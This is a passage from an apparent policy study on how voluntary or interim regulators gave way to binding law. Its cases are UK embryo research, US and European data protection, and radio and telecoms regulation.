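The government consulted the public in December 1986, and 70 per cent of responses supported a statutory authority. A formal proposal followed in 1987. In December 1988 the voluntary body became the Interim Licensing Authority, a name that implied it would be replaced. While Parliament was debating, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced births after genetic testing of embryos, which helps parents avoid passing on serious inherited diseases. Braude calls this a key factor in softening opposition, since the technique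 clearly depended on embryo research. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the new regulator replaced the interim one in 1991.

Warnock's recommendation took six years to become law. The voluntary authority did not come up with the plan for a regulator, and its inspections may have let ministers take their time. But opponents of embryo research were strong enough in 1985 to win a vote by a wide margin, so an earlier law might well have been Powell's. As the third view predicts, an event helped end the interim period, but it was a medical success rather than a disaster.

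Clinics and researchers were legally free to ignore the voluntary authority, though scientists who hoped for money from the Medical Research Council presumably had good reason to comply. The Act made it a crime to create or use an embryo outside the body without a licence.

The regulator took over the practice of licensing and inspection, but its register of treatments starts in 1991, and HFEA's *Regulating fertility treatment* confirms that it holds no records of earlier ones. The regulator therefore cannot tell adults whether their parents used donated sperm or eggs before then. The voluntary authority could have reduced this problem by collecting treatment records from the start, at least from the clinics that cooperated.

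### The 14-day limit

Warnock's committee recommended that nobody should keep a living human embryo for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation, not counting any time it was frozen. The primitive streak, a line of cells that is the first sign of the body's future axis, appears at about that point. At the time, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long, so the limit did not restrict any research scientists could do. This made it easy for the voluntary authority to adopt the limit in its guidelines and for scientists to accept it.

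The UK Parliament kept the 14-day limit and added criminal penalties. Under section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and the Act treats this as happening within 14 days. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Act greatly strengthened the obligation of a rule that was already precise when it was voluntary.

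The limit survived a major revision of the Act in 2008 and was still in force in 2023, when another review was under discussion. By then it was constraining research in practice, because researchers had learned to keep embryos alive almost to the legal limit. The early norm has lasted for decades, as path dependence predicts, but it has become more demanding with time. The voluntary authority could have changed the limit by rewriting its guidelines, whereas changing it now would take an act of Parliament.

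## Data protection

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, keep and use information about people. American and European law grew from nearly the same principles, which a US advisory committee published in 1973. Europe now has a board that can overrule national regulators, and one of its decisions led to a fine several times larger than the regulator had planned. The United States still has no general federal privacy law.

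### Fair information practices

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, who headed the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), asked a committee to study the harm that computerised records might do. Its members included computer executives, state legislators and social service managers. Most felt no urgency at first but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee was closer to a one-off inquiry than an interim institution, but its norms lasted after it disbanded.

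In July 1973, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice based on five principles. The Privacy Act, which President Ford signed about 17 months later, on December 31, 1974, included all five. The Department of Justice's *Overview of The Privacy Act of 1974 (2020 Edition)* lists the matching provisions.

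| Principle of 1973 | Provision in the Privacy Act |
|---|---|
| No system of personal records may be secret | Agencies must publish a notice describing each system |
| People can find out what their record contains and how it is used | A right to see the record, and a duty to keep account of certain disclosures |
| Information collected for one purpose needs the person's consent before it serves another | No disclosure without consent, with twelve exceptions |
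| People can correct their records | A right to request changes and to sue if the agency refuses |
| Organisations must keep data reliable and prevent misuse | Duties to keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete, and to protect them |

Congress also limited what agencies could collect in the first place, which the five principles had not done.

The third principle was weakened the most in the process. One of the twelve exceptions covers "routine uses", meaning disclosures compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the information. Each agency describes its own routine uses in an official notice, so it has considerable control over the exception's scope.

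The larger loss was in scope. The committee wanted the code to cover every automated system of personal records, public or private, but the Act covers federal agencies and leaves out most private companies. The committee also wanted violators to face criminal penalties and individuals to be able to sue for punitive damages.

The committee considered a federal agency that would license or register all such systems, but rejected the idea because the systems were too numerous and varied. It also doubted that "the necessary public support could be marshaled". It proposed that individuals, rather than a regulator, enforce the code through the courts. It urged private organisations to adopt the safeguards voluntarily until Congress acted.

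### The privacy board that Congress dropped

Some senators wanted more than lawsuits, and a bill sponsored by Sam Ervin of North Carolina would have created an independent Privacy Protection Commission. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the commission could have subpoenaed evidence, investigated complaints and examined agencies' plans for new data banks. Even this strong version of the board would mainly have investigated and advised, because it would have reported violations to other officials rather than punishing them itself.

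The committee's report quotes Alan Westin, who had directed a national study of data banks. He argued that if Congress waited beyond 1975, agencies would build large systems that would be "extremely costly to alter." He feared that the public would eventually have to choose between interrupted services and weaker rights. Pierson published the same argument about set-up costs a quarter of a century later.

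But the legislation was stuck in the summer of 1974. In a memo on August 9, the day Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, the HEW committee's former associate director, Carole Parsons, reported that a House committee had cancelled its session on the privacy bill for the fourth time that week because too few members had turned up. She expected little progress unless the new president showed strong interest (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *Privacy* files). Congress already had a text ready, and the Watergate hearings had exposed the misuse of personal files.

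The White House supported a privacy law but not Ervin's commission. A staff memo of December 4, also held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, objected to an "independent agency with quasi-regulatory functions" and proposed an advisory committee under the vice president. It also relayed reports of a possible deal in which the House would accept a study-only commission if the Senate gave way on criminal justice records, routine uses and partial coverage of organisations outside the federal government.

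The final Act closely resembled that deal. It exempted many criminal justice records, allowed routine uses and created a temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission to advise on whether the Act's principles should apply to private organisations. Pessimists can fairly cite this as a case of a body without powers taking the place of a stronger one. But the House bill had contained no commission, so the alternative may have been no commission at all.

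### The study commission of 1977

The commission had seven members and began work in June 1975. Its vice chairman was Willis Ware, who had chaired the HEW committee, according to the Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Privacy Act of 1974*. Parsons became its executive director. The people and ideas of 1973 had carried over, but the new commission was also an advisory body.

The Privacy Protection Study Commission first looked at how the Privacy Act was working. Its report, *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977), calls the Act "a large step forward" but describes agencies' compliance as "neither deplorable nor exemplary". The commission found a serious gap in the Act's definitions, which covered only records that an agency retrieved by a person's name, number or other identifier. Officials could search a database by characteristics such as age and occupation and find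 the same person without triggering the Act's protections.

The law had also turned out to be much cheaper than officials had feared. In 1974 the federal budget office predicted start-up costs of $100 million, followed by $200 million to $300 million a year. It later put the figures at about $29 million for start-up and $37 million for the first year of operation. An argument from cost would therefore have been weaker in 1977 than in 1974.

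Even so, the commission advised against extending the Act to the private sector. It thought that customers and the risk of lawsuits could discipline companies but not government agencies. With Watergate still recent, it also feared that one set of rules for everybody would require broad regulation and give the government an "unprecedented role" in monitoring information.

The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) proposed separate rules for each field, such as credit, insurance and medical care. People would gain rights to see and correct their records, and could sue when a company broke its duty of confidentiality. The commission recommended voluntary action for mailing lists and most employment records, but legal duties in most other areas, because it expected voluntary compliance to be "too uneven to be dependable".

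The commission also revived the idea of a permanent privacy body, which would have monitored the new laws, studied emerging problems, advised the president and Congress, and issued interpretations of the Privacy Act that federal agencies had to follow. It would have had no enforcement powers over companies. Those powers would have stayed with existing regulators and the courts.

Congress enacted very little of this. *Privacy Protection* (Relyea, 2005) counts 162 recommendations and some 200 bills that drew on them. The most important attempt, on insurance and medical records, failed in the last days of the Congress that ended in January 1981, and strong opposition discouraged further attempts for several years. One exception was a 1978 law that limited federal agencies' access to bank records. The commission had highlighted the problem of such access with the case of Mitchell Miller, a Georgia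 businessman whose banks had given investigators his records without telling him. The Supreme Court had held that he had no legal interest in the records.

By then the commission no longer existed. It had reported on July 12, 1977, and *Privacy protection study* (Krauss, 1978) dates its closure to September 30, 80 days later. The 1974 White House memo had proposed a three-year term, with the main report due after two years, so that the members could take part in whatever followed. Congress allowed two years for everything. After the commission closed, no official body had the job of promoting its 162 recommendations.

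### Privacy promises online

Commercial websites were the next test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, already had power to act against deceptive business practices, which let it punish websites that broke their privacy promises. But no general law required websites to make such promises, so a company that promised nothing ran less legal risk than one that promised a lot.

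The FTC took up the subject in the mid-1990s and began with voluntary standards. In 1998 it surveyed more than 1,400 websites and found that only 14 per cent of those in its general commercial sample gave any notice of what they did with personal information. It concluded that industry's efforts had fallen short. Congress passed a law on children's online data a few months later, after the FTC recommended one. The agency gave companies more time to improve their voluntary protections for adults.

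In July 1999 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation was still the "least intrusive and most efficient" approach. It cited an industry-funded survey in which 66 per cent of sites posted at least one statement about their information practices. This survey and the earlier one used different samples, so comparing them does not measure the improvement exactly, and a single statement could reveal very little about what a company did.

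In the next survey, the FTC (2000) used a stricter test, checking sites for four practices: notice of how they used data, a choice about those uses, access to one's own data, and security. The survey covered the 100 most popular commercial sites and a random sample of sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month.

| What the sites did | Random sample | Most popular sites |
|---|---|---|
| Followed all four practices | 20% | 42% |
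| Gave notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Displayed a privacy seal from an industry programme | 8% | 45% |

The seal programmes were the industry's own means of enforcement, but fewer than one in ten sites in the random sample displayed a seal. The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law setting minimum standards. Orson Swindle, who voted against, complained in a 27-page dissent that the majority had ignored the costs of legislation and dismissed real progress. Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, agreed that some law was appropriate but thought clear notice would usually be enough. He wanted the law to cover shops as well as websites.

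A new president took office in January 2001, and Timothy Muris became the FTC's chairman in June. eWeek's *FTCs Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* (2001) reported that in an October speech he said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation". He preferred to enforce existing laws, and CBS News (2001) reported that he planned to increase the resources for doing so by 50 per cent. He made clear in the speech, which the FTC published, that he did not necessarily speak for the other commissioners. But without its chairman's support, the agency was no longer an effective advocate for a law.

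Muris wanted better evidence on costs and benefits, and he was reluctant to support rules that applied only online. According to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*, privacy groups and some fellow commissioners replied that companies with good practices would now be at a disadvantage. By this argument, a careful company gains from a law that binds its competitors.

The years from 1998 to 2001 look like forestalling, because companies improved while a law was possible and the FTC cited the improvement as a reason to wait. But in 2000 the agency changed its mind and proposed a law despite the voluntary measures, partly because of its own surveys. It retreated after a change of government, and Congress might have rejected the proposal anyway. There is better evidence that voluntary measures delayed the FTC's proposal by about two years than that they defeated a law.

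The norm had also become narrower, because the FTC's four practices did not include the Privacy Act's limit on what an organisation may collect. A website could therefore have gathered far more data than it needed and still passed the survey if it explained this, offered a choice and met the tests for access and security.

### Federal privacy law in 2026

States eventually acted where Congress had not, starting with California's general privacy law in 2018. In June 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill to set the first national privacy standard. It would replace 22 state laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Supporters argued that a single set of rules would help small businesses, while critics objected that the bill would weaken existing protections in states such as California. Roll Call's *Consent questions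 raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported that they also disagreed about consent.

Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* called a federal privacy standard "long-elusive". *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by Captain Compliance, which sells privacy compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, but the number of bills doesn't show that a standard is close.

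The argument over state laws is also old. In 1977, banks, insurers and retailers asked the study commission to recommend exclusively federal rules so they wouldn't have to follow 50 sets of state rules. The commission refused. It wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

### Europe's first laws and the international guidelines

European governments were legislating at the same time. *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre* (González Fuster, 2014) traces the first data protection laws to the German state of Hesse in 1970, Sweden in 1973 and France in 1978. All three created a specialised public authority or commissioner. Sweden's inspectors licensed computerised registers of personal data, a system close to the one the HEW committee had considered too complicated for America.

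The different national laws created a trade problem, because a country with strict rules might stop companies from sending data to a country without them. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members included the United States and most of western Europe, adopted guidelines meant to protect privacy while keeping data moving. Their eight principles, which closely resembled those in American law, covered limits on collection and use, data quality, stated purposes, security, openness, individual rights and accountability. The guidelines were not binding and did not require any country to have a regulator.

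The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, turned similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature in January 1981. Countries that ratified it had to put the principles into their own law. In return, other members could not block data transfers to them solely on privacy grounds. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the treaty increased obligation but added little delegation, because it did not require an independent supervisory authority. A protocol added that requirement in 2001.

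In Britain, the treaty led to a law, but a modest one. In 1976 the government appointed a committee under Sir Norman Lindop. In December 1978 the committee recommended an independent data protection authority that would draft detailed, legally binding codes of practice for different kinds of organisation.

The government changed five months later, and the new ministers were in no hurry to act. They did so largely because Britain wanted to ratify Convention 108 and businesses feared losing access to data from abroad. The Data Protection Act 1984 created a compulsory register of computer users and a registrar who could enforce general principles. The registrar was to encourage trade associations to write their own codes of practice, but the Act did not give these codes the force of law. It also did not cover paper files.

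Lindop's committee had supplied a detailed plan six years before the law, but a commercial threat from abroad did more to produce it. The Act was weaker than the committee wanted, but it was binding and gave Britain a permanent official with a reason to ask for stronger rules.

### The Article 29 Working Party

By the early 1990s most members of the European Community had data protection laws, but they differed in strictness, and Italy and Greece had none. The 1995 Data Protection Directive set common requirements. It required each country to have an independent authority that could investigate, intervene in data processing and take legal action over violations.

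Article 29 of the directive brought these authorities together in a group. Each country sent one representative, and the European Commission and the authority for the EU's own institutions also took part. The group decided by simple majority and chose its own chair, while the Commission provided its secretariat. The directive gave it "advisory status", so neither companies nor national authorities had to follow its opinions.

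The group's tasks were to help countries apply the directive consistently, advise the Commission on new measures, assess privacy protection outside the EU and comment on industry codes. It could also take up subjects on its own initiative. The Commission could reject the group's advice, but had to report publicly on how it had responded.

Over 22 years the group produced more than 200 opinions and other documents. One of the best known, from 2007, explained when information counts as personal data. Companies had reason to read such opinions closely because the people who voted on them ran the authorities that could investigate a company. The group had no power of its own but nearly all its members did, which made it unlike most interim institutions. The European telecoms regulators formed a similar group.

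In its dealings with Google, the group coordinated the analysis well but could not turn a shared conclusion into one penalty large enough to matter to the company. In 2012 Google combined about 60 privacy policies into one and began sharing data across its services. The group asked the French authority to investigate on behalf of all its members, and in October the authorities sent Google joint recommendations. Google made no significant changes, so six national authorities opened their own cases. Spain fined the company €900,000 in December 2013, and France fined it €150,000 the next month, the most that French law allowed for a first offence.

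The Commission could also disregard the group. In 2000 it approved Safe Harbor, a scheme that let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles, despite the group's serious doubts about enforcement and gaps in the protection. The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had revealed the extent of American surveillance. The court was mainly concerned with government access to the data, so the ruling did not simply vindicate the group's early advice.

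The group had some influence on its own replacement. In 2009 it called for stronger national authorities and a more uniform law. In January 2012 the Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which included a new European board to replace the group. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, many of them reflecting company lobbying. Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 strengthened the bill's supporters, and the EU adopted the regulation in 2016.

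### The board and the WhatsApp fine

The European Data Protection Board replaced the working party on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Its members were again the national authorities, and Andrea Jelinek of Austria, who had chaired the working party, became its first chair. At its first meeting the board endorsed 16 of the working party's guidelines and related documents.

This carry-over was unusually smooth, but it does not show that old voluntary norms became law. The group had written these documents to explain the GDPR, mostly after the EU had adopted it, and they remained advisory after the board endorsed them. Unlike the group, the board had the power to settle disputes between authorities.

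Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads the case. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a well-founded objection, the dispute goes to the board. The board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its first deadline. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's.

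The first large fine under this procedure was against WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook. In December 2018, Ireland's authority began investigating whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Its draft decision proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight other authorities objected, and Ireland referred the dispute to the board.

The board ruled in July 2021. It found further violations, including a breach of the general duty of transparency. It also held that Ireland had to take the turnover of the whole Facebook group into account when setting the fine, and had to count each violation. The board named no figure but ordered a higher one. In September Ireland imposed €225 million:

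| Violation | Fine (€ million) |
|---|---|
| General duty of transparency | 90 |
| Clarity and accessibility of information | 30 |
| Information for users | 30 |
| Information about people whose data came from others | 75 |
| Total | 225 |

The final fine of €225 million was 4.5 times the top of the draft range and 7.5 times the bottom. Only part of the increase came from the €90 million for breaching the general duty, which the draft had not included. Without that amount, the fine would still have been €135 million, 2.7 times the top of the range. But €225 million was only about 0.3 per cent of Facebook's 2020 turnover, and the legal maximum was 4 per cent.

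Under the old directive, the other authorities could have criticised an Irish draft but not changed it. But the new procedure was slow, with almost three years between the start of the investigation and the fine. WhatsApp also challenged the board's decision in the EU's courts.

### Same principles, different institutions

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Did the law come sooner? | Probably, for federal records. For companies, no general federal law has come at all | National laws came first. The working party probably helped shape the GDPR but did not clearly hasten it |
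| Was the law weaker or stronger than the interim norm? | The Privacy Act kept the principles but dropped private companies | Stronger, with large fines and binding decisions |
| Who could refuse to cooperate? | Companies, unless a specific law or their own promise bound them | National authorities and the Commission could ignore the group, but companies were already subject to law |
| What ended the interim period? | The study commission's term expired, and the FTC's leadership changed | The GDPR replaced the group on a fixed date |

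The difference between the United States and Europe began with their first choices about enforcement. The HEW committee relied on courts and individual lawsuits, while the early European laws set up authorities. Those authorities gained staff, experience and an interest in stronger powers, and the 1995 directive gave them a way to take joint positions. The American advisory bodies closed soon after reporting. This fits Pierson's account of path dependence, although the arrangement that reinforced itself here was binding.

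The scandals also encouraged different laws. Watergate made Americans suspicious of government files, so a law restricting federal agencies was an obvious response, while a new agency overseeing private information was harder to win support for. The study commission also worried about the constitutional protection of free speech, which limits government control over the exchange of truthful information. Snowden's disclosures were about a foreign government that had obtained data through large American companies, so European legislators could respond by regulating the companies.

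Trade mattered at least as much, because European countries wanted data to cross their borders and each had reason to insist that its neighbours protect it. Businesses as well as privacy campaigners therefore supported a common binding law. American companies faced no comparable conflict at home until the states began to legislate. Many now want a single law too, but they are asking Congress to replace state rules that already bind them.

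## Telecoms

A radio station that left its assigned frequency could spoil reception of several other stations the same evening, whereas a website that ignored a voluntary privacy norm didn't disrupt other websites. Voluntary regulation of American broadcasting therefore broke down within months of the government conceding that stations didn't have to obey, and Congress passed a binding law the following winter. European telecoms regulators also agreed on voluntary rules, but when one regulator ignored them, the main effect was that some phone calls were overpriced. Governments there kept the voluntary network of regulators and gave it slightly more influence.

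### The radio conferences

Under a 1912 law, American radio stations needed a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress had written the law for ships and telegraph companies, before broadcasting to the public existed. *Broadcast Boundaries* counts about 60 broadcasting stations in early March 1922. Barnouw's *Tower in Babel* reports that more than 500 went on the air that year.

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called a conference in Washington that month and one in each of the next three years. He chose 13 people for the first conference's committee. About 500 people attended the fourth conference, including broadcasters, manufacturers, engineers, amateurs, members of Congress and representatives of listeners' associations. The conferences proposed which frequency bands each kind of user should have, and Hoover's department assigned stations their places in those bands.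 The department had some legal power because it issued the licences, but the rules that kept stations apart depended largely on consent. In a memoir published as American Heritage's *Radio Gets Policeman*, Hoover recalled that the conference agreed to accept him as umpire between meetings, "no matter what the legal right may have been".

The arrangement worked while there were spare channels. At a conference's request, American ships stopped using two wavelengths that disturbed broadcasts, and Britain, Canada and Newfoundland agreed to do the same near American coasts. But Hoover did not think consent was enough. In *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, he called the situation "simply intolerable" and wrote that his department had no adequate solution under existing law. Early bills never got beyond committee, according to museum.tv's *Federal Radio Commission*, and the third conference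 produced no legislation either.

By November 1925 the channels were full. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) records 578 stations sharing 89 wavelengths, with more than 175 applications waiting. The larger stations had also become more powerful, so the department had to keep those sharing a wavelength farther apart. The combined power of stations using at least 500 watts had grown from 67,500 to 236,500 watts in one year.

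The conference recommended that the department license no new stations until the number fell, and asked Congress for a law. Hoover told the delegates that until then everyone had "some feeling of doubt" about what a law should contain, because the technology was changing so fast. This supports the optimists' claim that ignorance delays legislation and that an interim institution can help overcome it. But ignorance does not fully explain the delay, since Hoover had been asking Congress to act for some time.

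The broadcasters' trade association also asked Congress for a law. It wanted stations licensed according to public need, but with "due consideration" for those that already existed. This would protect established broadcasters from the 175 applicants. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm gains when its rivals' costs rise, and an established station would gain even more from a rule that kept rivals off the air.

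### The rulings of 1923 and 1926

The first ruling concerned Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that sent wireless messages from New York. When its licence expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to renew it because he could find no wavelength that would not cause interference. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the federal appeals court in Washington held that he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference, but could not refuse an applicant a licence. The court agreed with an opinion the Attorney General had given in 1912, so the department had known about the limits of its power for more than a decade.

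Hoover could still tell a station which wavelength to use. He lost that power after a dispute with the Zenith Radio Corporation, which made radio sets and ran a station near Chicago. Its licence let it broadcast for only two hours on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times on a wavelength that the department had reserved for Canada. The government prosecuted the company and its president, Eugene McDonald. Less than six weeks earlier, McDonald had sat on the conference committee that declared the existing law inadequate.

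In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal judge in Illinois ruled for the company. He held that Congress had written regulations into the 1912 Act and had given the Secretary no authority to add his own. He also found that Congress had set no standard for dividing airtime between Zenith and General Electric, and thought that a law allowing an official to decide without one might be unconstitutional. In July the Attorney General concluded that the Secretary could not assign channels, set hours, limit power or issue licences of limited duration.

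### Interference

Many stations moved to better frequencies even if others were already using them, and some also increased their power five- or tenfold. The authorised channels were 10 kilocycles apart because two signals closer than that produce an audible whistle in a receiver, so a station broadcasting between two channels disrupted both, as well as its own signal. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) counted 129 stations broadcasting between channels when the Radio Act took effect. One commissioner said a listener might think he owned "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". Another 41 stations were on or overlapping the six channels reserved for Canada.

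The same commissioner estimated that 250 new stations had joined in, while Time's *Radio* puts the figure at more than 200. There were 732 stations when the commission started work in March 1927, only 154 more than at the last conference. Either many of the newcomers replaced stations that had closed, or the estimates are too high. The increase probably did less damage than the loss of order among stations that had previously kept to their places.

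The voluntary system kept hundreds of competing radio stations from interfering with one another for four years, with very little legal authority. But it depended on stations believing either that Hoover could punish them or that everyone else would comply, and after July 1926 they had little reason to believe either.

### What the Radio Act took from the conferences

In December 1926 Congress limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days and made every applicant sign away any claim to own a wavelength. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* followed on February 23 and included many of the conference's recommendations.

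| Fourth conference, 1925 | Radio Act, 1927 |
|---|---|
| License only stations that benefit the public | The test for a licence became "public convenience, interest, or necessity" |
| Require a permit before anyone builds a station | Adopted |
| Protect free speech and keep officials out of censorship | Adopted, with a ban on obscene, indecent and profane language |
| Allow appeals to the courts | Adopted |
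| Broadcasting licences of up to five years | Up to three years |
| Let the industry solve the problem of advertising | No limit on advertising, but stations had to announce who had paid for a programme |
| Give the Secretary of Commerce the power to license | A commission would license stations for one year, then mostly the Secretary |

Under the new penalties, anyone who broke one of the regulator's rules faced a fine of up to $500 for each offence, and anyone who violated the Act itself could face five years in prison. The Act also supplied the standard that the judge in the Zenith case had looked for, though it was very broad. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, called applying it "a rather appalling responsibility".

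In 1925, the committee on frequencies backed a request from agricultural colleges for "adequate, definite, and specific provision" for educational services within the broadcasting band. The Act required the regulator to distribute licences fairly among states and communities, but it reserved nothing for education.

### A one-year commission

The Federal Radio Commission, in the last row of the table, was a compromise. The House wanted the Secretary of Commerce to license stations, while the Senate wanted an independent body. Congress created a commission of five members, each from a different region, and gave it the licensing power for one year from its first meeting. After that, it would handle disputes, appeals and the revocation of licences, and the members' pay would drop from $10,000 a year to $30 for each day they worked.

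The commission's term was temporary, but it could refuse licences, so it was not an interim institution in the usual sense. It still inherited a good deal from the conferences. Two of its five members, Bellows and John Dillon, had served on the 1925 committee on frequencies, and Hoover lent it rooms for its first offices.

The Federal Radio Commission first met on March 15, 1927. Within weeks it moved the 129 stray stations back to proper channels, and in June it gave nearly every station a new assignment. It thought that no plan could end interference without closing at least 400 stations, but it did not close them because the Radio Act gave it no means of buying them out and it worried about exceeding its constitutional authority. It made stations share frequencies and issued 60-day licences so that it could adjust the plan. Its report lists 15 early appeals, the first from Zenith's station,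 and it rejected 11 of them.

A year was too short for this work, and Congress extended the commission's powers three times.

| Date of the law | Commission keeps its licensing power until |
|---|---|
| February 23, 1927 | One year after its first meeting (March 15, 1928) |
| March 28, 1928 | March 16, 1929 |
| March 4, 1929 | December 31, 1929 |
| December 18, 1929 | Congress provides otherwise |

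The first extension was 13 days late, so on paper the power had already passed to the Secretary. The others came 12 and 13 days before the deadline. The sunset clauses made Congress return to the subject, and it used the 1928 extension to add a substantial new rule. Members from the South and West thought the Northeast and Chicago had too many of the strong stations, so the rule required the commission to divide licences, frequencies, airtime and power equally among the five regions, and then among the states in each region by population.

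The commission carried this out in November 1928 by reassigning most of the country's stations. It set aside "clear channels", on which one powerful station could reach distant listeners at night without competition. Smaller stations shared the remaining frequencies, and many could broadcast only at certain hours.

### McChesney's argument

The media historian Robert McChesney argued in his 1993 book that this reallocation settled the character of American broadcasting before Congress had properly debated it. The commission favoured well-equipped stations that offered general programmes, which in practice meant commercial ones. It treated stations run by colleges, churches and unions as serving narrower interests and often gave them poor frequencies or daytime hours. Of 24 clear-channel stations the commission created, 21 were network affiliates. By the time educators had organised a campaign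 in the early 1930s, the networks had audiences, money and political allies in Washington.

Radio regulation shows the path dependence that Pierson illustrates with an urn, where early draws affect later ones. The commission made the early decisions under a one-year mandate, and each later decision had to start from the pattern they had set.

One reply is that broadcasting was already becoming commercial. In 1925 Hoover said that almost all of it was funded for the sake of publicity, and he praised the decision not to copy countries that taxed listeners to fund a government service. He also argued that six good stations broadcasting full time would serve a city better than 18 broadcasting a third of the time each. By then a good station cost at least $150,000 to build. When his department stopped issuing licences, newcomers had to buy existing stations. The Chicago Tribune could afford to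 do this, but the Chicago Federation of Labor could not.

This reply clears the commission of some of the blame, but it doesn't help the optimists much, because it traces the early choices to the voluntary conferences, where broadcasters and manufacturers were heavily represented.

A better reply is that Congress had several chances to change course. It extended the commission's powers three times, and in 1928 it rewrote the rules to help neglected regions but not neglected kinds of station. Until 1931 no broadcasting licence could last longer than three months, and every licensee had given up any claim to its frequency, so the commission could legally have redistributed the channels at almost any time.

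Congress did not vote on the question until 1934, when the Senate rejected, by 42 votes to 23, a proposal by Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield to reserve a quarter of all broadcasting facilities for non-profit stations. Seven years of commercial growth seems to have made the proposal harder to pass than it would have been in 1927, but nothing suggests that the Congress of 1927 would have passed it. The evidence fits a weaker version of McChesney's argument, in which the temporary commission reinforced a commercial system that it had not created.

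### The permanent commission

The bill for a permanent regulator came before the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce (1934) in March of that year. The bill carried out President Roosevelt's request to combine several agencies' powers over communications. The resulting Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulated telephone and telegraph companies as well as radio. Congress re-enacted most of the Radio Act, including the public interest test and the ban on censorship.

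Many of the staff stayed. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950), the old commission's assistant general counsel became general counsel of the new one, and the secretary and chief engineer kept their posts. Eugene Sykes, one of the five original commissioners, joined the new commission. The chief engineer, C. B. Jolliffe, had also served on a committee of the 1925 conference.

The FCC also inherited the question of non-profit stations. It held a hearing in the autumn of 1934 on whether to recommend reserving a share of facilities for them, and advised against it. Permanent legal powers did not make the commission independent of the industry it regulated. *The Shallow State* (Ernst, 2019) describes how network lobbyists and politicians seeking jobs for their supporters pushed the agency around for most of Roosevelt's first two terms.

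### Europe's voluntary network

European governments opened their telephone markets to competition in the 1990s, and each created a national regulator to stop the former monopoly from shutting out rivals. In 1997 these regulators formed an informal group to compare their work. In 2002 the European Commission added an official group, the European Regulators Group (ERG), to advise the Commission and encourage consistent decisions across the European Union. Like the data protection authorities in the Article 29 Working Party, the ERG's members had legal powers in their own countries, but the group had no legal power over them.

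Its main tool was the common position, a text that set out how regulators should handle a problem. One dealt with termination rates, the fees a caller's network pays another network for delivering a call to its customer. The caller can't choose a cheaper network to deliver the call, so each company has a monopoly over access to its own customers. EUbusiness reported that fixed-line companies paid mobile companies, on average, nine times as much as they received from them.

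Regulators capped these rates, but often let one company charge more than another. Suppose network A charges 10 cents a minute and network B charges 6 cents, and each sends the other a million minutes of calls. B pays A €100,000 and A pays B €60,000, so A gains €40,000 even though the traffic is equal. A regulator might allow this temporarily to help a new company with higher costs, but the company then has less reason to reduce those costs.

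In December 2007 the regulators agreed that rates within a country should normally be equal, after a transition and with some exceptions. ERG's *Termination Rates for SMP Market Players* (2008) set out a plan to bring members into line and found that most had already taken some action. Part of this progress predated the agreement. The common position itself (ERG, 2008) noted that the differences between mobile rates had narrowed significantly from 2004 to 2007.

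In 2010 BEREC, the group's successor, compared 30 countries and found that mobile rates were fully equal in 10, partly equal in 12 and unequal in 8. Of the other 20, nine had made a binding decision on a date for full equality, seven had announced a process for setting one, and four had no firm plans. Some regulators thought conditions in their countries justified unequal rates for the foreseeable future. The common position had moved most of its signatories toward equal rates, but at very different speeds, and nobody could force the remaining four to follow.

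The European Commission (2009) was less positive about termination rates in general. After examining more than 850 draft decisions by national regulators on telecoms markets, it found that rates still differed by more than national circumstances could explain.

### From the ERG to BEREC

In November 2007, a month before the agreement on termination rates, the Commission proposed a European Electronic Communications Market Authority. Its reasons were that EU rules were applied inconsistently and the market was fragmented, according to the European Parliament's file *Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC) and the Office* (2007). The file is named after the body that eventually emerged.

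In June 2008, almost all the member states opposed the authority, according to a later European Parliament entry. Most agreed that the rules should be applied more consistently, but they wanted to settle what a new body should do before deciding its legal form. The national regulators, who stood to lose influence, also preferred to strengthen their own network. The governments' alternative was a Group of European Regulators in Telecom, which had nearly the same name as the existing group.

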